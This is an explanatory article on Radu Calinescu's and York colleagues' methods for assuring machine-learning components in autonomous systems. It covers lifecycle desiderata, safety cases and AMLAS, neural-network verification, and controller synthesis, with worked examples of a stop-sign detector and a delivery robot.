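# Radu Calinescu on how the safety of machine learning and AI should be certified

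## What does Calinescu say must be assured before machine learning is used where it can cause harm?

Radu Calinescu is Professor of Computer Science at the University of York, in England, and works on methods for showing that autonomous systems such as robots and self-driving cars are safe. According to the personal homepage *Radu Calinescu*, Calinescu leads a research team called Trustworthy Adaptive and Autonomous Systems and Processes, whose work ranges from the theory of probabilistic models to robots for healthcare and assistive care. According to an older version of the page, Calinescu spent six years at an Oxford software company, then held posts at Oxford and Aston universities before joining York in 2012. Calinescu also led the Safety of AI theme of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Throughout this career, Calinescu has specialised in formal methods, which are mathematical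 techniques for proving that a design has a stated property.

Readers have to piece together Calinescu's position, mostly from joint papers, because no interview, lecture text or evidence to an official inquiry that sets it out in full appears to be public. He gave an inaugural lecture in May 2022 on why autonomous systems must keep working amid uncertainty and disruption, but the University of York's notice gives only a title and a short abstract. The fullest statement is a long survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). Rob Ashmore came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body. All three state that they contributed equally, so the survey's claims belong to all of them.

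### Assurance, certification and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system or component is safe enough for its intended use. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. A manufacturer may have excellent evidence that its product is safe but no certificate, and an authority may certify a product against requirements that miss the real danger.

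A safety case connects them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) intend the finished case to support a decision about whether to deploy the system, possibly with a regulator's oversight. They give the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home. A physically identical robot working in a factory would need a different argument because the hazards differ.

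In their survey on assurance, Ashmore and colleagues set out which evidence a developer should produce and how. They don't offer a certification standard, since they set no threshold at which an authority should grant approval.

### Why the usual methods fall short

Engineers who write safety-critical software by hand start from requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for each part, and turn those into code. An assessor can trace a line of code back to the reason it is there.

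A learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, leaves no such trail. To build one that recognises stop signs, people collect pictures of stop signs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network until its errors on those pictures are small. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, so the training data stand in for the specification. Ashmore and colleagues observe that the workflow includes no formal, traceable breakdown of requirements. If the pictures are wrong, the specification is wrong, and reviewers have no document in which they could spot the mistake.

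Neural networks are also hard to test. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code's statements or branches that their tests run. A neural network repeats the same few arithmetic operations with different learned numbers, and it typically does the same amount of work for every input. A tester can therefore run nearly all of its code with a handful of photographs and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as counting the neurons that a set of tests activates. As of 2019, though, nobody had shown how useful a given level of such coverage was in practice, so nobody could set a pass mark.

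Software testers have learned from decades of failures to look for numeric overflows and buffer overruns. The equivalent list of known problems for machine learning was short in 2019. It included overfitting, where a network fits the noise in its training data and then does badly on new data, and backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data to control the network's answer to chosen inputs.

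Bloomfield and Rushby, two computer scientists outside York, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. If they are right, extra evidence about a network will never bring it up to the standard of well-engineered conventional code. The survey's conditions for deployment are largely compatible with this view, since one of them is that the rest of the system can tolerate the network's mistakes.

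### Fourteen properties in four stages

Ashmore and colleagues argue that assurance must cover every stage of the machine learning lifecycle: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. They reason that to assure any engineered artefact, people have to understand the process that produces it and puts it to use. They posted their survey in May 2019, and a refereed version followed in *ACM Computing Surveys* (Paterson, Calinescu and Ashmore, 2021). Earlier surveys had each covered a single stage, activity or type of machine learning.

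For each stage of the machine learning lifecycle, Calinescu and his co-authors define desiderata, the properties that its output should have to count as assurance evidence. They also list the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

| Stage | Output | Desiderata | Open challenges in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data sets for training and for verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | 11 |
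| Model learning | A trained model | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable | 10 |
| Model verification | A verified model and a verification result | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible | 8 |
| Model deployment | The model at work inside a system | Fit-for-purpose, tolerated, adaptable | 6 |

The stages form a loop. If a network performs badly in training, the team goes back for more or better data. If it fails verification, the team returns to the data or the training, depending on what went wrong.

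Ashmore and colleagues support the claim with a review of more than two decades of research on methods. They report no experiment in which teams that pursued all fourteen properties built safer components than teams that relied on a good final test. Their case depends heavily on examples showing that faults can enter at every stage and that later stages may fail to remove them.

**Data management.** A data set is relevant if it matches the behaviour that developers want in the operational domain, the range of conditions and inputs the system is meant to handle. A data set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. A less visible problem occurs in some medical data sets, where patient identifiers take distinctive values for people who already have the diagnosis, so a network can learn to predict the diagnosis from the identifier instead of the symptoms.

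Balance concerns the data set by itself. There should be enough examples of each class and of each range of a feature such as age. A common problem is that most of the volunteers are between 20 and 40. Accuracy covers sensor errors and labelling. Labelling can be difficult because two people may disagree on whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Completeness takes more explaining. It concerns how samples spread across the possible inputs, and Ashmore and colleagues define four sets of inputs to make the idea precise. The input space, *I*, contains everything the network can accept. For a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, that comes to 256^65,536 images, a number more than 150,000 digits long, and nearly all of those images look like static. The other three sets lie inside *I*:

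- The operational space, *O*, contains the inputs to expect when the system works in its intended domain.
- The failure space, *F*, contains the inputs that may arrive when some other part of the system has failed.
- The adversarial space, *A*, contains the inputs that may arrive during an attack.

A fly on the camera lens belongs in *O* and a cracked lens belongs in *F*. Both might leave a dark blotch across the road in the picture, but their causes differ, so an engineer has to look for them in different places. The engineer learns about flies, which are part of the environment, by studying the places where the car will drive, and finds cracks, which are a state of the system, by working through the architecture and considering what each failure would do to the image. Sometimes the architecture removes the problem, as when the system withholds pictures taken by a camera that has failed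 its built-in test. A team can photograph real flies, but it will usually simulate broken equipment for reasons of cost and safety.

A team can use the scheme to work out what to cover, but not to judge when it has covered enough. The survey lists completeness over *O* and over *A* among the things that nobody could yet measure. Completeness over *A* is hard to measure because a team can try every attack it knows and still miss one it doesn't know.

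**Model learning.** A performant model does well on measures that reflect the job. Ashmore and colleagues complain that researchers over-report simple scores without saying why they matter in the operational domain. For example, if one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is right 99 percent of the time even though it misses every pedestrian.

A robust model can handle inputs unlike those in its training data, such as a flooded road or the output of a failed sensor. A reusable model can serve in a system it was not designed for. For example, a network trained to recognise faces at login might help to detect a tired operator. Reuse saves money, but it can bring old faults into the new system, and the existing assurance evidence applies only where the original assumptions still hold. An interpretable model gives people information they can use to analyse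 its output. In 2019 no method usefully explained a complex network as a whole, although several could explain individual decisions after the fact.

For model verification, the desiderata apply to the evidence. It should be comprehensive, covering all the requirements and operating conditions as well as the properties from the earlier stages. It should be contextually relevant, which for a car means that robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast. It should also be comprehensible to the people who must act on it. A developer who learns that a network misses white cars driving away on forest roads knows which pictures to collect next, whereas a list of altered pixels would not show this. The formal methods of the time were rigorous but did poorly on contextual relevance and comprehensibility.

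**Model deployment.** The same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another, so evidence about the model alone is never enough to show that it suits a particular system. "Tolerated" means that the wider system can detect an occasional wrong output and replace it with something safe, perhaps the last good value or the output of a simpler, conventional program. "Adaptable" concerns updates. One suggestion for a self-driving car is to install them only when the car is stationary and empty, with the brake on and the doors locked. Ashmore and colleagues cover assurance only up to the point where the model is integrated into the system, and state that assurance of the overall system is beyond their scope.

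The same data properties appear in AMLAS, the later York method for building a safety case for a learned component. McDermid and colleagues describe its data phase as requiring relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

### One fault, followed through

Ashmore and colleagues mention the German road signs only to illustrate relevance. Their definitions make it possible to follow the fault further.

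Suppose a team building a car for Britain reuses a large, well-labelled collection of pictures of German road signs. The fault is easy to catch at the data management stage if someone compares the requirement ("roads in the United Kingdom") with where the pictures were taken.

During model learning, the team holds back some of its pictures to check progress. These also show German signs, so the error falls. The engineers also add artificial fog and tilt the images, and every number they check improves as the network becomes robust to these changes on German signs.

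Model verification should guard against this, but the network will pass if the verification data come from the same German collection. The survey calls for a separate verification data set, which an independent team can use, but that set also comes out of data management. A formal proof of local robustness could succeed as well. Local robustness means that a network gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a given input, so the proof would show only that small changes to a German sign do not alter the answer.

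The car is then driven in Britain, where the sign for the national speed limit is a white disc with a black diagonal band. It resembles the German sign that ends local restrictions. A network that has only German categories must assign the sign to one of them, and may well do so with high confidence. Only the deployment stage remains, where a monitor might detect that the inputs have changed and switch to a fallback, provided that somebody built the monitor and that it reacts in time.

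A final test can reveal only the faults that its inputs trigger, and choosing those inputs well requires knowing how the data came about. A week of test driving in Yorkshire would have been enough to expose a fault this crude, but a team that insists on British roads for its final test has already thought about relevance, which is part of data management. That knowledge matters more as faults get subtler. If the data contain British signs but hardly any temporary ones from roadworks at night, a week of driving could easily miss the gap, and a verification set from the same source would share it.

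### The open challenges, then and now

The survey lists 35 open challenges, 11 of them in data management, more than in any other area. According to the survey, only one of those 11, the effect of imbalanced features on performance, relates to the core process of learning a model. The others include detecting backdoors, showing that synthetic data resemble the real world, and keeping several human labellers consistent. Machine learning researchers mostly worked with the same few public data sets, so they had little reason to study how to collect good data. Updating was also neglected. Only two of the methods in the survey supported it, perhaps because hardly any manufacturer had a large fleet of autonomous systems in use.

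This was the position in 2019. Two of the deployment challenges bear directly on the road sign story, and neither looks settled in 2026.

One requirement is the timely detection of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in operation and those used in training and testing. Most methods in 2019 needed many operational inputs to detect a change, so they were little help when a car first met an unfamiliar junction. Ashmore had worked on a way to check inputs one at a time, by drawing boxes around regions of the training data, but data with many dimensions, such as images, remained hard. York's later work puts more effort into planning for the shift. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain, and they devote a separate phase of their method to keeping it safe outside. That is sensible, but the system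 still has to recognise that it has left the domain. The March 2026 programme of the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* included a transport panel whose topics included how to assure systems that learn and adapt, which is weak evidence that the standards community has no agreed answer.

The other is a suitable measure of confidence in a model's output. One candidate in 2019 estimated confidence from the errors a model had made on similar inputs in the past. This requires a definition of how far apart two inputs are, and it is not obvious how to define that for two street scenes. In *DeepDECS*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues have since used verification techniques to capture the uncertainty of a perception network, and then to generate a controller, the part that decides what the system does, that accounts for it. This helps someone designing a controller, but it does not supply a measure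 of confidence that would suit any model in any setting, which is what the survey called for. Research on the wider problem continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, lists as active a Calinescu project on modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour, within a group that is looking for new ways to represent different sources of uncertainty.

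## How should the evidence be combined into a case for safety?

A team that pursued all fourteen properties would have data reports, training logs, test results and perhaps a proof or two, but nobody could tell from these alone whether the car is safe. Calinescu and colleagues want developers to write down which document supports which claim, and what else must be true for that support to hold.

The idea of a safety case is older than self-driving cars. Kelly (2003), writing from York, described how European regulators had moved from prescriptive codes to expecting developers to argue, with evidence, that their systems were acceptably safe. Developers often communicated these arguments poorly, and Kelly presented Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as a way to improve them.

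### Goal Structuring Notation

GSN is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. York researchers had first tried to use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study in Britain's national assessment of university research, industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a method for breaking down software requirements. The tree has these parts:

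- A **goal** is a claim, for example that a detector meets its safety requirements.
- A **strategy** is the way the author splits a claim into smaller ones. A **justification** gives the reason for splitting it that way.
- **Context** fixes what the claim is about, such as which car and which roads.
- An **assumption** is something the author takes as true without arguing for it.
- A **solution** is the evidence, such as a test report.

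Whoever writes the safety case starts from the main claim and splits it until each remaining claim is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it. A reader can then trace upwards from a test report to see which claims would lose their support if the report were wrong.

A safety argument pattern is a tree of this kind with blanks in it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) prints the blanks in curly brackets. The top claim in its first pattern is that a component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment, with the component's name left blank. A team building a self-driving car would write in "the object detection component", and might enter "System and architecture report 2.04" in the blank for the system description. The pattern already includes the strategy, which is to argue first about how the team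 developed the component and then about how they deployed it. It also includes an assumption that earlier safety work gave the component the right requirements.

Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new system. If another team copied the car's finished argument for a delivery robot that drives on pavements and changed the names, every box would still read sensibly. But the ready-made assumption would be false, because nobody has worked out how a pavement robot might injure a toddler. Leaving blanks in the pattern helps because the team has to supply its own details, although a hurried team could still fill a blank with the title of a report that nobody has read.

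### From patterns to AMLAS

The York group published templates first and a full method later. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) provides a template for arguing one claim, that a trained model satisfies its safety requirements in its operating context. The template marks each item the claim depends on, including the requirements, the model, the data and the test results. For each one, the team using the template adds a second argument for trusting it, built around the lifecycle desiderata from the 2019 survey.

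In one of their examples, the original requirement is that small scratches on a camera lens should not overly affect accuracy. The team makes this measurable by requiring accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of up to 1 millimetre. For evidence, it adds synthetic scratches to the training pictures and then tests with lenses that were physically scratched in a laboratory. Picardi and colleagues also ask for a development log, since teams often tune networks by trial and error without recording why they made changes. They left deployment to future work and called producing the safety requirements an open challenge.

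*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) added an initial scoping stage, which ties the component to the hazards of the whole system, and a proper deployment stage at the end. The same six people, including Calinescu, wrote the 2025 journal paper, which keeps the six stages and divides deployment into smaller steps.

| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
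|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment (the top claim) |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements; results of checking them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
| 3. Data | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log and validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
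| 4. Learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Results of tests on unseen data, and of any formal proofs | The model satisfies each of its requirements |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration test results | The requirements still hold once the model runs in the system |

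The team works through the stages alongside development.

Scoping comes first because AMLAS supports claims about safety, which Paterson and colleagues distinguish from claims about reliability or performance. A reliability figure measures how often a component fails, but whether a failure hurts anyone depends on the system and where it is used. Missing a stop sign is less dangerous if the car also has a map that shows the junction, and a false alarm is more dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

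In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use "safety" and "reliability" interchangeably when they calculate probabilities because, they argue, counting dangerous failures takes the same statistics as counting all failures. But they too rely on hazard analysis to identify the failures that matter, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In their traffic-light example, calling a red light green is a safety failure, while calling a green light red is a performance failure.

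### A stop-sign detector, from hazard to claim

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Their figures are hypothetical, not measurements from a real vehicle.

The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. To decide how many misses are tolerable, they suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, which would give a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Given how many stop signs a car meets in that distance, the team can work out a permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the team next works out how many of those frames the network must get right. The car's stopping distance on a bad road determines how early it must do so. The result is three safety requirements:

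- **SR1:** within 80 metres, the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 percent of frames.
- **SR2:** the probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1 percent in each frame.
- **SR3:** it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The paper gives no miss rate or sign count behind these figures, so a reader can't check the 95 percent. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second gives the network about 180 chances to detect the sign, which is plenty. But at the same frame rate, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about 18 false detections a minute. SR2 therefore makes sense only if the part of the car that decides when to brake waits for several detections.

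In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into measurable ones for the network. The model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well the boxes it draws overlap the true ones. Combining them loses information. For example, a detector that never raises a false alarm but misses 10 percent of the signs altogether has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, but it breaks SR1. Paterson and colleagues state that the team must justify the threshold by showing that it secures all three safety requirements, but they don't supply that justification. However, their team also compares candidate networks directly against SR1 and SR2 in the learning stage, which should catch such a detector.

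The score must also hold up as conditions change. The team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations.

The data requirements follow from this. Pictures must resemble those from the car's own camera, show only signs found on UK roads, and cover each viable combination of conditions. Each labelled box must contain the whole stop sign, and every sign in the Highway Code must appear equally often. The data fall short of these requirements in realistic ways. Too few pictures show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Some wildlife warnings are rare, so the team merges them into one class, which balances the classes but does not meet the requirement as written.

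The pictures also come from Germany, which is the same fault the 2019 survey used as its example of irrelevant data. The team removes the signs that do not apply in Britain. That satisfies the wording of the requirement, but Germans drive on the right, so many of the remaining signs will be on the opposite side of the road from British ones. An assessor should ask whether the network has learned to detect signs mainly on that side.

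The team uses YOLO, a popular object detector, as the model, and may start from a network built for an autonomous truck. Several versions pass the internal tests. The team picks one that no other version beats on both misses and false alarms, and records why.

Verification uses pictures that the developers have not seen, with added hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A tool called DeepCert gradually increases the fog. In the illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If fog in normal driving never exceeds that level, the team may claim that the detector is robust to fog. Somebody still has to establish how thick fog at level 0.5 would be on a real road. The stated aim was to match a highly competent human driver in fog, but the example includes no measurement of how well such a driver performs.

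Finally, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. The team reruns the verification on that computer to check whether SR1, SR2 and SR3 still hold. If they do, the team can complete the top claim that the object detection component satisfies its three safety requirements on the roads described in the environment document. The claim still rests on the assumption that those were the right requirements.

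### The system around the component

Evidence for that assumption has to come from the level above. McDermid and colleagues place AMLAS inside a larger scheme that divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A process called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, from its operating context and hazards to its final verification. Two more processes connect SACE to AMLAS. Engineers use one to look for errors in the car's picture of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision, and the other to look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the picture were perfect. Another process covers ethics, including who benefits, who bears the risk and whether that is fair.

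The authors hold that autonomy adds to established safety engineering without overturning it. Engineers still look for single points of failure and ask what happens when each part breaks. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for years with a good safety record, but physical barriers keep people off its tracks. A driverless car on an open street must handle whatever it meets, and nobody can fully specify good driving. The scheme adds steps for these difficulties to a process that aircraft engineers would recognise.

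This is persuasive about the process, but it does not resolve Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough for classical assurance. McDermid and colleagues also report wider experience with AMLAS than with SACE, so AMLAS depends on an assumption that the less-tried method has to support.

### Objections to safety cases

The published criticism is of assurance cases in general, a method that the York group shares with the railway, nuclear and defence industries. None of it appears to single out Calinescu. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four complaints from earlier work: people writing assurance cases get little guidance on building a good argument, they are prone to confirmation bias, the method relies on a strong regulatory culture, and it captures uncertainty badly. AMLAS is a fair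 answer to the first complaint, at least for learned components.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and a person whose job is to argue that a car is safe has a strong incentive to do this. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is the best-known source of this objection. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised her view that the regulator also adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence and stops acting as their adversary. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Critics also cite the British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and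 Gas Industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety".

Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked Rae in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs in the United States do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, who knew of companies presenting the same case for the same equipment under both systems, saw no systematic bias. This is one expert's experience, and it shows at most that other forms of certification may be no better.

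Habli and Hawkins, who both co-wrote AMLAS, concede some criticisms of safety cases in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, written with Alexander. The three call the risk of confirmation bias credible and judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor, but they reject other criticisms, such as the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. In their view, the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards, which hardly anyone has studied.

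AMLAS guards against the bias only at verification, where people independent of the developers are supposed to choose test data with an adversarial mindset. However, none of the six patterns has a box for evidence against a claim. If a test fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage, but the argument has no set place for doubts that remain.

### How much evidence is enough?

A team can fill in every part of a safety argument and still have weak evidence. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed" and suggest that the published examples will help people interpret it. Hawkins and colleagues require domain experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk. That is reasonable, since university researchers have no authority to decide how many deaths a society should accept. But it leaves open how much testing a team needs once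 that level is set.

If a detector finds the sign in all 59 of 59 independent frames, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 95 percent of such signs. Testing all 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage this way would take about 100,000 frames, and frames from the same drive are not independent. AMLAS does not require such a calculation.

Dong and colleagues try to supply the numbers. They start with a tolerable risk for the whole system and use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to work out how often each component may fail. For a classifier, they define the probability of failure as

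λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*,

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the network misclassifies the input *x* and 0 otherwise, and *Op*(*x*) describes how likely *x* is to come up in use. An error on a common input therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one. They estimate λ by dividing the possible inputs into small cells, testing the network within a sample of them, and weighting the results.

This approach depends on several assumptions, including that the collected data represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Calinescu and his co-authors concede that independence is hard to justify. They also find no agreed answer to how safe is safe enough. For an underwater robot, they propose human divers as the benchmark, but note that the lack of statistics on how divers perform could make the comparison difficult.

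Some researchers would put a number on confidence in the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique would give practitioners trustworthy results, because proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, add that the calculation needs a reliable confidence value for each part of the argument, and those values are uncertain and partly subjective.

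Burton and Herd, who build on AMLAS, ask instead where the uncertainty comes from. They conclude that a convincing case may be possible if either the environment and task or the system's behaviour is well understood. If all three are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with current methods. They advise restricting where the system works at first and loosening the limits as evidence from operation comes in. By this test, a convincing case may be possible for a stop-sign detector, because its task is narrow and people agree on what a stop sign is. It would be much harder to make one for a network that must recognise every hazard on a city street.

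Experience with AMLAS is encouraging but limited. Researchers have applied it to a satellite system that detects wildfires, to software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, and to emergency braking for pedestrians. McDermid and colleagues point out that the braking study involved none of the AMLAS developers. These studies show that people can complete the process, but no study appears to have compared the safety of systems built using AMLAS with that of systems built using another method. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues were still running case studies to assess how feasible and effective AMLAS is.

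They also describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose original hazard analysis missed problems that emerged after deployment. In one case, the system gave the correct diagnosis but marked too little of the tissue. The team then reopened the hazard analysis, as AMLAS requires.

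## What can formal verification guarantee about a system with a learned component, before and during its use?

A proof is the strongest kind of evidence a team can put into a safety case. Formal verification means proving mathematically, or checking exhaustively, that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The guarantee covers only that model and that property, and both are hard to get right when the system has a learned component.

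### Proofs about the network alone

Much of the formal work on neural networks aims to prove local robustness, which means that a network *f* satisfies *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within a distance ε of a given input *x*. A tester can try a few thousand of these inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them.

To find such a proof, a typical tool starts with the range of values that each input may take. It then calculates the range that each neuron can produce, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If these ranges guarantee that the original class keeps the highest score, the property holds. Often the ranges are too loose to show whether it holds, so the tool splits the problem (for instance, into the case where a neuron is on and the case where it is off) and tries again. The number of cases can double with every split, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

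Researchers measure the field's progress in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and eleven in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The benchmarks now include large image classifiers, but a typical question still covers one image and one value of ε, and the tool must answer it within a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

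They also report that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two classes can therefore fall on either side, depending on the software that runs the network. Previously, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it, so the organisers tightened their rules in 2026.

A proof of local robustness shows only that a network gives the same answer for nearby inputs, so a network that consistently mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement can pass. The choice of distance measure is also a problem. In a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white moves the image by 1 under the usual straight-line distance. A thin fog that brightens every pixel by 0.1 moves it by 25.6, because the small changes add up over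 65,536 pixels. A proof that covers that fog would also have to cover images in which someone has painted over a sign 25 pixels across, and a good network should not give the same answer for those.

The 2019 lifecycle survey rated formal methods weak on contextual relevance for this reason. DeepCert, the tool that raised the fog level in the stop-sign example, measures how much an image has changed by the amount of fog instead of the difference in pixels, but someone first has to write a realistic formula for fog.

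### Designing a controller around the network's mistakes

A network will sometimes be wrong, so the controller has to allow for its errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes how the DeepDECS method generates such a controller.

Engineers first run the network on a labelled test set and count its errors separately for inputs that pass certain checks and inputs that fail them. One check is whether the network's confidence, after a statistical correction, is at least 0.8. Another is local robustness, which the system can compute for each input as it arrives. The engineers then put the error rates into a Markov chain, a model made up of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Finally, a search program proposes controllers, and a probabilistic model checker computes how likely each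 one is to keep the system within its safety limits.

Local robustness is used here as evidence that an answer is probably right, which is a more modest use than in a proof about the network. If it is poor evidence, the error counts will show this. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a useless check. The proof treats the error rates as exact, but in practice each added check divides the test set into twice as many groups, so each rate is estimated from fewer cases.

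In the first case study, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. In the model, the chance of meeting one is 80 percent, and in a quarter of those meetings the two are on course to collide, so a robot that never waited would collide one time in five. The robot must avoid collision at least 90 percent of the time and complete its journey as quickly as possible.

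The confidence check passed 28,843 of 49,000 test cases. When no collision was coming, the network was right in 95 percent of the cases that passed and 50 percent of the others. When a collision was coming, the network missed it in 7 percent of the cases that passed and 11 percent of the others. So the check is mainly good at exposing false alarms, but it also helps the robot decide when to move. The counts imply that a "clear" prediction was wrong 0.7 percent of the time if it passed the check and 4 percent if it did not.

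With one check, the controller has four settings, each the probability of waiting after one combination of answer and check result. Varying each setting in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers, and searching them all took less than an hour on a laptop. Controllers that used either check came closer to the results possible with perfect perception than controllers that used neither. Using both checks was better still, though the second added much less than the first. When the researchers designed controllers assuming that the network was always right, the predicted results differed from the actual ones.

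The second case study concerns a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network, trained on data from people in a driving simulator, classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller chooses among eight combinations of light, sound and vibration, and must keep total risk and total nuisance to the driver below set limits over a 45-minute trip. The search took five hours on five processors. Again the checks improved the trade-off, but this time the confidence check did much better than the local robustness check. Running both on one prediction took about 110 milliseconds, which is fast enough because the system has seconds to detect a distracted driver.

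These are good results for a method that needs no access to the inside of the network. However, both evaluations took place in simulation, and the guarantee depends on the test set resembling the operational domain. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. Even in their own robot study, the origin of the test set is unclear. They report 49,000 test cases but describe holding back a fifth of 20,000 simulated encounters, and they do not explain the difference.

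### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show what the guarantee means. A delivery robot stands at a kerb and decides whether to cross. Danger is present 10 percent of the time, and the network misses 5 percent of dangers. A check passes in 80 percent of cases, whether or not there is danger. The network misses 1 percent of dangers when the check passes and 21 percent when it fails, which gives the average of 5 percent:

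0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05.

If the robot moves on every "clear", the risk that it moves into danger is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per decision. If it moves only on a "clear" that passed the check, the risk falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0008. But it then also waits in a fifth of the cases where the road is safe.

Now suppose that the test set was unrepresentative and the true miss rate in checked cases is 3 percent.

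| Rule | Calculated risk per decision | True risk per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move on every "clear" | 0.0050 | 0.0066 |
| Move only on a checked "clear" | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |

The stricter rule is still better, but its actual risk is three times the calculated figure. If the safety case included a claim that the risk was below 0.001, that claim is false even though the proof contains no mistakes, because the model used in the calculation did not match the real world.

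If the robot waits and looks again, a simple Markov chain of this kind also assumes that its chance of error on the second look doesn't depend on whether the first was wrong. But if low sun caused the first error, it will probably cause a second.

### Verification that continues during use

One remedy is runtime verification, here meaning that the formal analysis is repeated during operation with updated estimates of the model's probabilities. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (2012), Calinescu, Ghezzi, Kwiatkowska and Mirandola argued that software that reconfigures itself as conditions change needs fresh verification while it runs. In 2018 Calinescu and colleagues, including Habli and Kelly, extended the idea to the safety case in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Developers complete as much of the safety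 argument as they can in advance, and the running system supplies new verification results for the remaining parts when it changes its configuration.

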